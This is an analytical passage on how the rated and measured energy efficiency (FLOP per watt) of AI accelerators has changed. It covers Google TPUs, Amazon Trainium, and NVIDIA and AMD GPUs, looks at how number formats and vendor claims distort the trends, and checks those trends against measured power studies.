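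Google also gave v5p three times as much main memory as v4, 2.3 times the memory bandwidth and faster links to other chips. These changes help programs that spend time waiting for data but lower the rated efficiency. At 5 picojoules per bit, the rough estimate from Ho and colleagues, the additional bandwidth alone would use about 63 watts at full speed.

Ironwood is five times as fast as v5p in BF16 and uses 1.8 times the power. It has two compute dies in each package and larger matrix units, at 256 by 256 cells. A grid with sides twice as long does four times as many multiplications per cycle but takes in only twice as many input values, which halves the reads per multiplication. Smaller transistors have also helped raise FLOP per watt across the generations.

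Larger grids can leave more cells idle, which peak ratings don't reflect. In 2017, Jouppi and colleagues modeled a version of TPU v1 with a 512 by 512 grid and found that it would be slightly slower on average. One network used 600 by 600 matrices. The original grid could cover such a matrix in nine steps, taking 18 microseconds in total. The larger grid needed four steps, but each took four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds, and many of its cells were idle. The problem is smaller for today's large language models, whose matrices are usually thousands of numbers wide.

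Ironwood alone raised the average growth rate of FLOP per watt since v2 from 32 to 40 percent a year. The series skips Trillium, the sixth generation, because Google built it mainly for inference. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes Trillium as 67 percent more energy-efficient than the earlier v5e, with 4.7 times its peak performance per chip. If both figures use peak ratings, a Trillium chip needs 2.8 times the power of a v5e.

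### From cost to power

Google's engineers long judged chips by performance per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes buying and running a computer. In the 2017 paper, they used performance per watt instead, because Google did not want to disclose what it paid for chips and power is correlated with total cost.

By 2026, Jouppi and colleagues describe performance per watt as the more highly regarded of the two measures, because companies now have difficulty getting enough electricity for new data centers. If a site can draw only a fixed number of megawatts, its total FLOP/s is that power multiplied by the FLOP per joule of its hardware. Cheaper chips can't make up for low efficiency once the site has used all its power. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* also lists power and chip supply as binding constraints on data centers.

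Jouppi and colleagues concede that a better measure than peak FLOP/s per watt of TDP is needed. They cite a 2024 recommendation by Vahdat and two co-authors to use average power and "goodput", the rate of useful progress after subtracting time lost to failures and restarts. Google reported 93 percent goodput when it trained its Gemini 2.5 model on v5p pods. The efficiency series does not account for these losses or for the power that chips draw when running real programs.

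The paper's carbon data come closer to that measure. They give the emissions from electricity per operation the chips actually performed, which equal

emissions per joule ÷ measured FLOP per joule

Without credit for Google's purchases of carbon-free energy, emissions are 793 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ operations for v4, 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood. If emissions per joule are the same for all three, the ratios between these figures equal the gains in measured efficiency.

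| Step | Published peak efficiency | Peak efficiency in BF16 | Measured efficiency, from carbon data |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 to v5p | 1.06 times | 1.06 times | 1.1 times |
| v5p to Ironwood | 5.6 times | 2.8 times | 3.7 times |
| v4 to Ironwood | 6.0 times | 3.0 times | 4.1 times |

Measured efficiency grew by 42 percent a year between v4 and Ironwood, compared with 56 percent in the published peak series and 31 percent in BF16. The measured rate may be higher than the BF16 rate because some of the work on Ironwood used FP8, or because programs on Ironwood came closer to the chip's peak than programs on v4 did. The measured data also show little improvement for v5p and a large one for Ironwood.

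Vahdat also writes that Google's data centers deliver six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. That works out to 43 percent a year, but the gain includes changes to software and buildings as well as chips, and he does not define computing power.

### TPUs announced in 2026

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists peak ratings of 12,600 and 10,100 trillion FLOP/s in FP4, a format that Ironwood's published ratings do not include. Gupta and Mugazambi promise up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt but do not list either chip's power in watts.

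The change of format also complicates the comparison between pods. Google gives the TPU 8t pod 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly three times Ironwood's 42.5 × 10¹⁸, but Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* notes that the new figure is for FP4 and Ironwood's is for FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units, so each TPU 8t chip should reach about 6,300 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, 37 percent more than an Ironwood chip.

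The TPU 8t's power therefore depends on how Google measured the promised doubling of performance per watt. If Google compared both chips' peak FP8 ratings, a TPU 8t would need about a third less power than Ironwood. If it compared the TPU 8t's peak in FP4 with Ironwood's in FP8, the TPU 8t would need 37 percent more power and would be no more efficient than Ironwood in FP8. An increase in power would better fit the pattern of the last two generations. Google may also have measured the gain on real programs, in which case the chip's power can't be worked out from peak ratings.

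Excluding format changes, average growth in FLOP per watt from v2 to 2026 would be 46 percent a year under the FP8 reading and 35 percent under the FP4 reading. Google's product page still listed both chips as "coming soon" in November 2026.

That month Google added two more systems. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, and TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that Google had not yet published specifications for either. Google Cloud expects the 8i Max to provide more computing power per square foot and per watt because it fits twice the silicon into the same rack space. Denser packing explains the gain per square foot, but as with NVIDIA's two-die GPUs, it does not by itself raise FLOP per watt.

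### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon also designs its own accelerators, called Trainium. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, should have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, up from a target of six times a year earlier. Calculating the gain in FLOP per watt from either target would also require the power consumption of both chips.

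Amazon attributes part of the higher target to AI agents that ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's circuits and made one important training circuit 30 percent more energy-efficient. The effect on the whole chip depends on how much of its power that circuit uses. If the circuit used half, the chip would do about 13 percent more work per joule.

Some of Amazon's other efficiency work would not appear in a peak rating. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip with built-in fast memory. Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, and the second chip takes over when the model generates its answer, so data travel a much shorter distance. Amazon's Ergo model produces up to 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on the combined system, compared with 400 on Trainium3 alone. Amazon says the system also uses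 less power for the same work. This saving comes from moving data shorter distances, not from more efficient arithmetic.

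## How the trend changes with the number format

A growth rate for FLOP per watt applies only to the number format in which it was measured. Google's switch from BF16 to FP8 doubled the last value in its published TPU series, and the newest NVIDIA and AMD chips have improved far more in some formats than in others.

The table gives peak efficiency in billions of FLOP per joule, based on dense ratings. The A100 and H100 figures use ratings and thermal design power (TDP) from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, and the B200 figures use a datasheet from NVIDIA (2026). The B300 and Rubin ratings come from NVIDIA's page on its eight-GPU servers. The MI355X ratings come from AMD's brochure, and those for the MI455X, launched in July 2026, come from AMD's product page. The FP64 column uses tensor core ratings where they are higher than those of ordinary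 units.

| Chip | TDP (watts) | FP64 | FP32, ordinary units | FP16, tensor cores | FP8 or INT8, tensor cores | FP4, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 300 | 18 | 35 | none (71 on ordinary units) | none | none |
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 26 | 52 | 417 | none | none |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 49 | 49 | 780 | 1,560 (INT8) | none |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 96 | 96 | 1,413 | 2,827 | none |
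| B200 (2024) | 1,000 | 37 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 1,100 | 1.1 | 68 | 2,045 | 4,091 | 12,273 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 | 14 | 57 | 1,739 | 7,609 | 15,217 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 1,400 | 56 | 112 | 1,798 | 3,595 | 7,190 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 2,000 (assumed) | 2.5 | 158 | 2,515 | 10,065 | 20,130 |

The power figures for the two newest chips are uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that NVIDIA raised Rubin's power from 1,800 to 2,300 watts, along with its clock speed and memory bandwidth. AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts, so the FLOP-per-watt figures in the last row are upper limits.

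A rack of 72 MI455X chips uses more than 245 kilowatts, or about 3,400 watts per chip counting the rest of the rack. At that power, the MI455X would reach 11.8 trillion FLOP per joule in FP4. It would be more efficient than a 2,300-watt Rubin in that format if it used less than about 2,650 watts.

### Growth rates by format

Least squares fits to the NVIDIA chips, dated by calendar year, give a different growth rate for each column.

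| Format | Chips in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year with Rubin at 1,800 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | P100 to H100 | 31% | 2.6 | not affected |
| FP32, ordinary units | P100 to Rubin | 5% | 13 | 7% |
| FP16, tensor cores | V100 to Rubin | 20% | 3.8 | 22% |
| FP8 or INT8 | A100 to Rubin | 27% | 2.9 | 30% |
| FP4 | B200 to Rubin | 30% | 2.6 | 47% |

Among formats of 32 bits or fewer, FLOP per watt has grown faster in the shorter ones. FP4 has the least data, with three chips in two years, and its growth rate shifts by 17 percentage points depending on which power setting is used for Rubin. Excluding Rubin would also change the FP16 growth rate, to 24 percent a year. All these rates are well below the 55.4 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted to FP16 data since 2007, because their series includes the arrival of tensor cores.

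Measured efficiency rises much faster when each chip is rated in its best format than when the format is held fixed. From the V100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4, efficiency rose about 37-fold in nine years, or 49 percent a year. In FP16 alone, it rose only 4.2-fold, or 17 percent a year. The remaining factor of 8.75 is the ratio between Rubin's FP4 and FP16 ratings. On a logarithmic scale, shorter formats account for about three-fifths of the total gain.

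### The B200 and the B300

A single growth rate for FLOP per watt can be misleading, and the B200 and B300 are the clearest example. According to NVIDIA, both have 208 billion transistors made with the same manufacturing process, so they differ mostly because of how NVIDIA chose to use the silicon.

FP16 efficiency fell from 2.25 to 2.05 trillion FLOP per joule, because the rating stayed the same and TDP rose by 10 percent. FP8 efficiency fell by the same proportion. In FP4, the dense rating rose by half, from 9,000 to 13,500 trillion FLOP/s, and efficiency rose by 36 percent. (Del Sozzo and colleagues use a slightly higher rating of 14,000 trillion, which makes the gain 41 percent.)

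With the B300, NVIDIA cut throughput in some number formats to raise it in others. For a server with eight GPUs, NVIDIA lists 296 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 with the B200 and 10 trillion with the B300. The server's sparse INT8 rating fell from 72,000 trillion operations per second to 3,000 trillion. The B300 does about a tenth as much INT8 arithmetic per joule as the A100 of 2020, so anyone using INT8 to track progress in low-precision arithmetic would see a steep drop in efficiency.

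Even within FP4, whether efficiency rose or fell depends on sparsity. Both chips are rated at 18,000 trillion FLOP/s for sparse FP4, so sparse efficiency fell by 9 percent, while dense efficiency rose by 36 percent. Sparsity adds only a third to the B300's dense rating, so the usual practice of halving the sparse rating would give the wrong dense figure.

The versions that NVIDIA sells with its Grace CPU follow the same pattern at higher power. NVIDIA lists the Blackwell GPU at 10,000 trillion dense FP4 FLOP/s and up to 1,200 watts, and Blackwell Ultra, the B300's design, at 15,000 trillion and up to 1,400 watts. From Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, FP4 efficiency rises by 29 percent and FP8 efficiency falls by 14 percent.

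### The decline of FP64

FP64 efficiency grew by 31 percent a year up to the H100, faster than FP16 efficiency on tensor cores has grown since the V100. FP64 efficiency then fell by a factor of 84 in three years. Rubin recovered part of the loss, but it still does 85 percent less FP64 arithmetic per joule than the H100.

AMD made the same cut a generation later. The MI355X is rated at 78.6 trillion FP64 FLOP/s, while the MI455X is rated at 5 trillion and needs more power. AMD plans a separate chip for scientific users, the MI430X. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* reports that it will have 288 trillion FLOP/s of FP64 in hardware and will ship in the first half of 2027. Anyone drawing an FP64 trend line for "data-center GPUs" would soon have to choose between two product lines that have little in common.

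NVIDIA supplements its FP64 hardware with software that splits each FP64 number into shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces on tensor cores and combines the results. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 200 trillion FLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication emulated this way, against 33 trillion in hardware. At 2,300 watts, the emulated figure is 87 billion FLOP per joule, close to the H100's 96 billion. However, the emulated figure applies only to matrix multiplication, and each operation it counts consists of many lower-precision operations.

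Comparison tables can easily mix emulated and native ratings. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists matrix FP32 at 400 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin and 315 trillion for the MI455X. Rubin's figure is emulated, and its native rating is 130 trillion.

The loss of FP64 hardware may hurt scientific programs less than you would expect from the ratings. NVIDIA projects in a June 2026 datasheet that Rubin will run some simulations of fluids and oil fields three to four times as fast as its Grace Hopper systems, which use H100-class GPUs. Many such programs spend most of their time waiting for memory, which is several times faster on Rubin. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts for each Rubin GPU and 700 for each older one, so a fourfold speedup would give about 1.6 times the work per joule.

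### Speedups over FP32 on the same chip

Comparing formats on a single chip avoids differences in age, manufacturing process and TDP. In 2023, Epoch AI divided each chip's rating in a shorter format by its FP32 rating for a set of 47 machine learning accelerators, leaving out chips that gained no speed from the shorter format. The average speedups were about 5 times for TF32, 8 times for FP16 on tensor cores, 13 times for INT8 and 18 times for INT4.

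These ratios are also ratios of FLOP per watt, because a datasheet gives one TDP for the whole chip:

(FP16 rating ÷ TDP) ÷ (FP32 rating ÷ TDP) = FP16 rating ÷ FP32 rating

Rated efficiency is peak FLOP/s divided by TDP, so the TDP cancels when comparing two formats on the same chip. In operation, the chip may draw different amounts of power in the two formats. If an H100 drew only 500 watts for FP32 but its full 700 watts for FP16, it would be about eleven times as efficient in FP16, rather than the fifteen times implied by its ratings.

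Epoch AI estimates that FP32 FLOP per watt doubles every 3.0 years. At that rate, a factor of 5 equals about seven years of progress, a factor of 8 equals nine years, and a factor of 13 equals about eleven years.

The averages are already well below what current chips offer. The next table sets them beside three NVIDIA chips.

| Format, relative to FP32 | Epoch AI average, 2023 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
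|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 8 | 15 | 30 | 31 |
| INT8 or FP8 | 13 | 30 | 60 | 135 |
| INT4 or FP4 | 18 | none | 120 | 269 |

Bit length explains only part of these ratios. TF32 drops 13 of FP32's 32 bits, which could not by itself make a chip 15 times as fast. Epoch AI also credits instructions built for matrix multiplication, data compression in hardware and the removal of unneeded data buffers. It says NVIDIA probably optimized the H100 for the shorter formats, which would mean FP32 got less of the chip. The ratio can rise because the shorter format improves or because the maker neglects FP32. Both happened between the H100 and Rubin, as FP32 efficiency fell by 41 percent.

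### When halving the bits more than doubles the speed

Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their trends, reasoning that readers could extrapolate from FP16 because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. They noted one exception, the B300, whose rated speed in FP4 is about three times that in FP8. Such exceptions have become common among the chips of 2026.

| Chip | FP8 ÷ FP16 | FP4 ÷ FP8 | FP4 ÷ FP16 |
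|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AMD MI355X | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B300 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Rubin | 4.4 | 2 | 8.75 |
| AMD MI455X | 4 | 2 | 8 |

If the wiring that feeds a tensor core sets the limit, halving the length of the numbers should give a factor of two, because the same wires can carry twice as many of them. The multipliers would allow up to a factor of four. NVIDIA and AMD have probably sized the circuits in their newest chips for FP8 and FP4, so FP16 runs at whatever rate those circuits can still provide.

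From the B200 to Rubin, FP16 efficiency fell by 23 percent while FP8 efficiency rose by 69 percent. Extrapolating FP8 efficiency from FP16, as the rule suggests, would have wrongly predicted a fall.

AMD's MI455X is rated at 20,100 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, four times the MI355X's dense rating of 5,033 trillion. Tom's Hardware lists 10,000 trillion for the MI355X, which appears to be its sparse rating, so the gain looks only twofold.

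### Huang's law, step by step

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law for mixing number formats. It compares the P100's 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 with the B200's 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in sparse FP4.

FLOP per watt depends on the exact version of each chip. Epoch AI lists 19 trillion FLOP/s for the P100 version that fits standard server slots, which has a TDP of 250 watts. The 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet is for the GPU sold with a Grace CPU, which uses up to 1,200 watts. The version for ordinary eight-GPU servers reaches 18,000 trillion.

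Without sparsity, the newer GPU's rating falls to 10,000 trillion FLOP/s. Switching to FP16, the format of the older figure, lowers it further to 2,500 trillion. The newer GPU's TDP is 4.8 times that of the older one.

| Comparison | Gain, 2016 to 2024 | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 to sparse FP4, as presented | 1,053-fold | 139% | 0.8 |
| FP16 to dense FP4 | 526-fold | 119% | 0.9 |
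| FP16 to dense FP16 | 132-fold | 84% | 1.1 |
| FP16 to dense FP16, per watt | 27-fold | 51% | 1.7 |

About a thirty-eighth of the original multiple remains. Comparing the faster P100, which reaches 21.2 trillion FLOP/s at 300 watts, with the 1,000-watt B200 instead gives a 32-fold gain, or 54 percent a year. Both results are close to the 55.4 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues reported for a period that also includes the arrival of tensor cores.

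Tensor cores sped up the V100 by a factor of four. Dividing the 27-fold gain by that factor leaves a gain of 6.9 times, or 27 percent a year, which doubles FLOP per watt every 2.9 years. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have improved at roughly the same pace since 2017.

### Rubin's tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt

Chip makers increasingly advertise efficiency as the number of tokens a language model produces per unit of power. In its June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA projects that a server with eight Rubin GPUs will produce up to ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as one with eight B200s. The projection is for the model Kimi K2-Thinking, with 4,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output.

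The chart compares sparse FP4 performance for Rubin with dense FP4 performance for the B200, according to its footnote. Rubin's sparse rating is 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, 5.6 times the B200's dense rating of 9,000 trillion. Rubin's dense rating is 35,000 trillion, which is 3.9 times the B200's. Because Rubin's TDP is 2.3 times as high, its dense FP4 performance per watt is only 1.7 times the B200's, or 2.2 times if Rubin runs at 1,800 watts. In FP16, Rubin has no advantage per watt at either power setting.

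Peak arithmetic per joule explains a factor of 2.4 to 3.1 of the tenfold gain, even counting sparsity for only one of the two chips. Memory bandwidth doesn't explain the rest, because Rubin's 22 terabytes per second, against 7.7 for the B200, is 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per watt. Links between GPUs became twice as fast, but at 2,300 watts power more than doubled, so link bandwidth per watt fell.

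The rest has to come from software, the way these improvements combine, and the choice of where to compare. A server can process many users' requests together, which yields more tokens per joule but makes each user wait longer. NVIDIA plots tokens per megawatt against tokens per second for each user, so "up to" ten times is the ratio at a favorable speed per user. Near the older server's top speed per user, its output per megawatt drops toward zero, and the ratio between the two servers can become arbitrarily large.

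Two older claims in NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet break down in a similar way. Both are projections for a language model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The H100 has no FP4 tensor cores, so its best format is FP8.

| NVIDIA's claim | Claimed gain | Rated gain per watt, formats as advertised | Rated gain per watt, same dense format | Gain not explained by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack against H100 servers | 25 | 2.9 (FP4 against FP8) | 1.5 (FP8) | 8.5 |
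| B200 server against H100 server | 12 | 3.2 (FP4 against FP8) | 1.6 (FP8) | 3.8 |
| Rubin server against B200 server | 10 | 2.4 (sparse against dense FP4) | 1.7 (FP4) | 4.1 |

The 25-fold claim assumes conditions that are unfavorable to the H100. Each user must receive a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second. By NVIDIA's figures, each H100 produces 3.5 tokens per second, so serving one user takes nearly six of them. A GPU in the GB200 rack produces 116 and can serve nearly six users. An operator who could accept slower responses would run the H100s with larger batches and see a smaller gap.

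These claims can be true, but each applies to one model, one response time and one set of software, and the result can change without any change in the hardware. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that software changes improved performance per watt on the DeepSeek V4 model by up to five times in one month. FLOP per watt, calculated from ratings, did not change in that month.

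Jon Peddie Research reports that AMD claims the MI455X has up to 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X, though the MI455X's FP4 rating is only four times as high.

### Whether an FP4 operation does as much useful work

A B200 performs four times as many operations per joule in FP4 as in FP16, and Rubin performs nearly nine times as many. FP4 may still not produce more useful results per joule if the task needs more operations in that format or the results are worse.

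A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so programs cannot simply round 16-bit numbers to 4 bits. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 values a shared scaling factor in FP8 and gives each whole table of numbers a second factor in FP32. Blocks of small values and blocks of large ones can then both use the full 4-bit range. The block factor adds half a bit per value, for a total of about 4.5 bits.

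For inference, NVIDIA reported in 2025 that NVFP4 is close to FP8 in accuracy, often within about 1 percent. If that holds for a given model, one FP4 operation can replace one FP8 operation with almost no loss, and most of the rated gain in FLOP per watt is real. However, NVIDIA sells the chips, and some models and tasks may lose more accuracy. A 1 percent loss may also matter more in a long chain of reasoning than in a single short answer.

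When memory speed limits text generation, the gain comes from fetching less data. Going from 16 bits to 4.5 bits reduces the data by a factor of about 3.6, so Rubin's FP4 advantage over FP16 for such work is closer to 3.6 than to 8.75.

Some operations also have to stay in a longer format. Let s be the share of operations in FP4, r the ratio of the chip's FP4 rating to its FP16 rating, and k the number of FP4 operations needed to replace one in FP16. If arithmetic is the limit and the chip always draws its TDP, the energy relative to an all-FP16 run is

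(1 − s) + s · k / r

If 90% of the operations were in FP4 and k were 1, a B200 would do 3.1 times as much work per joule as in FP16, rather than 4 times. Rubin would do 4.9 times as much, rather than 8.75 times. If the lower precision required 20% more FP4 operations, the B200's gain would fall to 2.7 times.

Users may get less of an efficiency gain than the ratings imply. In a June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA projects that Rubin in FP4 will run Llama 2 70B, a language model, up to eight times as fast as Grace Hopper. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for Rubin and 700 for Grace Hopper, so Rubin would produce up to 3.1 times as much output per joule. That is less than half of the 6.9 times implied by the ratings, which are for FP4 on Rubin and FP8 on the older GPU.

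Training is harder in short formats because each step makes tiny changes to the weights, which rounding can erase. In 2023, Epoch AI noted that training often used higher precision than the lowest the hardware supported, to preserve accuracy. NVIDIA's 2026 projections for science still use FP8 to train two large language models and BF16 for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The largest projected training speedup is sixfold, which amounts to 2.3 times as much work per joule. The FP8 ratings would imply 3.4 times as much.

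NVIDIA advertises Rubin for training in FP4 and projects that training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as B200s. It credits this partly to a fourfold rise in FP4 speed, but the projection does not depend on FP4, because Rubin's FP8 rating is also 3.9 times the B200's. At 2,300 watts each, a quarter as many Rubin GPUs would use 42 percent less power than the B200s they replaced. A model that had to train in FP16 would need 56 percent as many GPUs, which would use 29 percent more power than the B200s.

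## Checks against measured power and installed systems

Nearly all the growth rates so far come from dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its thermal design power (TDP), both taken from datasheets. In use, a chip usually runs below its peak FLOP/s and seldom draws exactly its TDP, so its actual efficiency can be well above or below its rated efficiency. The published trends apply to chips in use only if the ratio of actual to rated efficiency has stayed about the same over the years.

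Peak ratings assume the boost clock, so a chip that has to slow to 80 percent of that speed to stay at its TDP gets at most 80 percent of its rated FLOP per watt. Most programs get less, because some units sit idle while waiting for data or other chips. Epoch AI puts machine learning training at 20 to 70 percent of peak.

### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

Let u be the share of peak FLOP/s that a program reaches, and p the share of TDP that the chip draws while running it. Then

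efficiency in use = rated efficiency × u / p

A constant u / p leaves the growth rate unchanged, but a drift in the ratio alters it:

slope in use = rated slope + yearly change in ln(u / p)

Suppose rated efficiency doubles every 3.0 years, and programs fall from 50 to 40 percent of peak over ten years while p stays constant. The slope falls from 0.231 to 0.209, and the doubling time becomes 3.3 years. If the same drop happens between two chips released two years apart, the doubling time calculated from those chips is 5.8 years.

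This error is therefore mainly a risk for short series. Even if utilization had risen from 20 to 70 percent over the 18 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues cover, the rise would have added only about 7 percent a year.

Differences in how makers define TDP affect the measured growth rate in the same way. They hardly matter in a series from one company that keeps its definition. In a mixed dataset covering 14 years, if all the chips in the second half came from makers whose TDP figures were 20 percent higher for the same real power, a true growth rate of 26 percent a year would look like 24 percent.

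### Matrix multiplication on the A100 and the GB200

Multiplying large matrices should bring a chip closer to its rating than almost any other program. *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores* (2022) reports measurements on the A100, with each multiplication repeated for at least two seconds. In FP32 on ordinary units, the chip reached up to 67.0 billion FLOP per joule. The 400-watt A100 has a rating of 49 billion, so it would have beaten its datasheet by 37 percent. (The 250-watt version has a rating of 78 billion and would have fallen 14 percent short.)

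A chip can exceed its rated efficiency because the rating is peak FLOP/s divided by the chip's power limit, and a program may draw less power than the limit. The A100 can't exceed 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, so at 67.0 billion FLOP per joule it was drawing at most 291 watts.

The researchers mainly aimed to get FP32 accuracy from tensor cores by splitting each number into two shorter ones. The A100 reached 121 billion useful FLOP per joule with FP16 pieces, 81 percent more than on its ordinary units, and 80.9 billion with TF32 pieces. These figures are far below the A100's FP16 rating of 780 billion, partly because each useful operation takes several operations on the tensor cores.

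*Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports a similar test on NVIDIA's GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a Grace CPU. The researchers read the GPU's power from NVIDIA's monitoring tool while the GPU multiplied matrices of random numbers, first in ordinary FP32 and then with BF16x9, which splits each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers and replaces one multiplication with nine. For matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 and larger, BF16x9 was on average about 40 percent more energy-efficient than ordinary FP32.

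The ratings suggest a much larger gain. A B200's BF16 rating is 30 times its FP32 rating, so even with nine BF16 operations in place of each FP32 operation, it should do 3.3 times as much work per joule. The measured gain is smaller partly because the speedup was less than the ratings imply and partly because the BF16x9 runs drew more power. The ordinary FP32 runs took more than twice as long but used only about 1.4 times the energy, so their average power was at most about 70 percent of that of the BF16x9 runs.

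FP32 trends based on TDP may be too slow, because older GPUs probably came closer to their power limit during FP32 arithmetic than recent data-center chips do. Recent chips don't reach the limit when they do FP32 arithmetic on ordinary units, but a GPU from 2010 had no tensor cores, so the same work probably used more of its limit. If p fell from 1 to 0.7 between 2010 and 2023, and u stayed the same, the FP32 doubling time would be about 2.7 years, rather than Epoch AI's 3.0. Nobody seems to have measured enough of the old cards to confirm this.

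Measured efficiency also depends on matrix size. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested FP64 multiplication on H100s and H200s under different power limits, with 50 runs on each of 16 GPUs at every limit. It used 32,768 by 32,768 matrices because the H100's tensor cores spent more and more time waiting for memory as matrices grew beyond that size.

### The same training run on two generations

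Complete programs have gained less from new chips than the ratings imply. In an early sign of this, Desislavov and colleagues estimated a gain of 10 to 33 percent from the V100 to the A100, though they assumed that each chip drew its full TDP.

*Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) measured energy use for the next step, from the A100 to the H100. The researchers trained FourCastNet, a neural network for weather forecasting, on both chips with the same settings. The average power in the table is the energy divided by the GPU-hours.

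| GPUs | A100 energy (kWh) | H100 energy (kWh) | A100 time (hours) | H100 time (hours) | A100 power (watts per GPU) | H100 power (watts per GPU) | H100's gain in work per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120.70 | 115.63 | 139.92 | 105.32 | 216 | 274 | 4% |
| 16 | 144.87 | 145.31 | 43.28 | 32.26 | 209 | 282 | 0% |
| 32 | 175.72 | 174.25 | 28.42 | 20.72 | 193 | 263 | 1% |

The H100 took about a quarter less time than the A100 but used almost the same energy. By the ratings for the 400-watt A100 and the 700-watt H100, the H100 should have done 1.8 times as much work per joule in FP16 or TF32 and about twice as much in ordinary FP32, so the choice of number format can't explain why it saved so little energy.

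The H100 used a much smaller share of its peak speed (u) than the A100 did, and a smaller share of its power limit (p). Its rated speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but four H100s ran only 1.33 times as fast as four A100s. The H100 drew 39 percent of its 700-watt limit, while the A100 drew 54 percent of its 400-watt limit. The lower p offset only part of the loss from the lower u.

The number of GPUs affected energy use more than the GPU generation did. In the runs on 4 and 16 GPUs, each training step processed 16 samples in total. Using 16 GPUs instead of 4 left each GPU with one sample and raised energy use by 20 percent on the A100 and 26 percent on the H100.

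The researchers also recorded power over time. The A100's draw fluctuated widely and repeatedly fell back to a baseline, while the H100's was steadier. They took the steadier draw as a sign that the H100 was running more efficiently, but the energy totals give little support to that interpretation.

If we take the better result at each step, measured efficiency rose about 1.4-fold from the V100 to the H100, compared with 3.4-fold in the ratings. This comparison is rough because the programs differ. A fixed program also puts a new chip at a disadvantage, because developers usually enlarge their models and batches to keep a faster chip busy. By contrast, in Google's carbon data, which cover whatever its TPUs were running at the time, measured efficiency grew faster than the BF16 ratings.

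### New software on the same chips

Estimating inference energy from operation counts is similarly risky. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) reports that estimates based on FLOP or theoretical utilization are too low, and that the benefit of an optimization depends heavily on input and output lengths, the software and the chip.

ML.ENERGY, a research project, directly measures the energy use of AI models. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, is another source of measurements. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) relies on the power readings that GPUs provide to software, partly because GPUs account for 50 to 70 percent of the power that a data center sets aside for AI work. A fair comparison of two GPU generations requires a method like the one in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026). On H100s and B200s, the researchers wait until a server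 is handling as many requests at once as its settings allow, then divide the energy it uses by the number of tokens it generates. They repeat this for many batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. They use BF16 by default and list FP8 versions of a model separately.

The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (February 2026) uses measurements taken over time, with the model and hardware held fixed, to examine how a year of software optimizations reduced energy use.

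Software updates can improve efficiency as much as several years of new chips. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that NVIDIA raised the token output of one Blackwell Ultra system by a factor of up to 2.7 in six months, running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If the system drew the same power throughout, its energy per token fell by 63 percent. If the software kept the chips busier and raised their power by a third, energy per token still fell by half. The rated FP16 efficiency of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs has grown by 28 percent a year since 2017, a rate at which a 2.7-fold gain takes four years.

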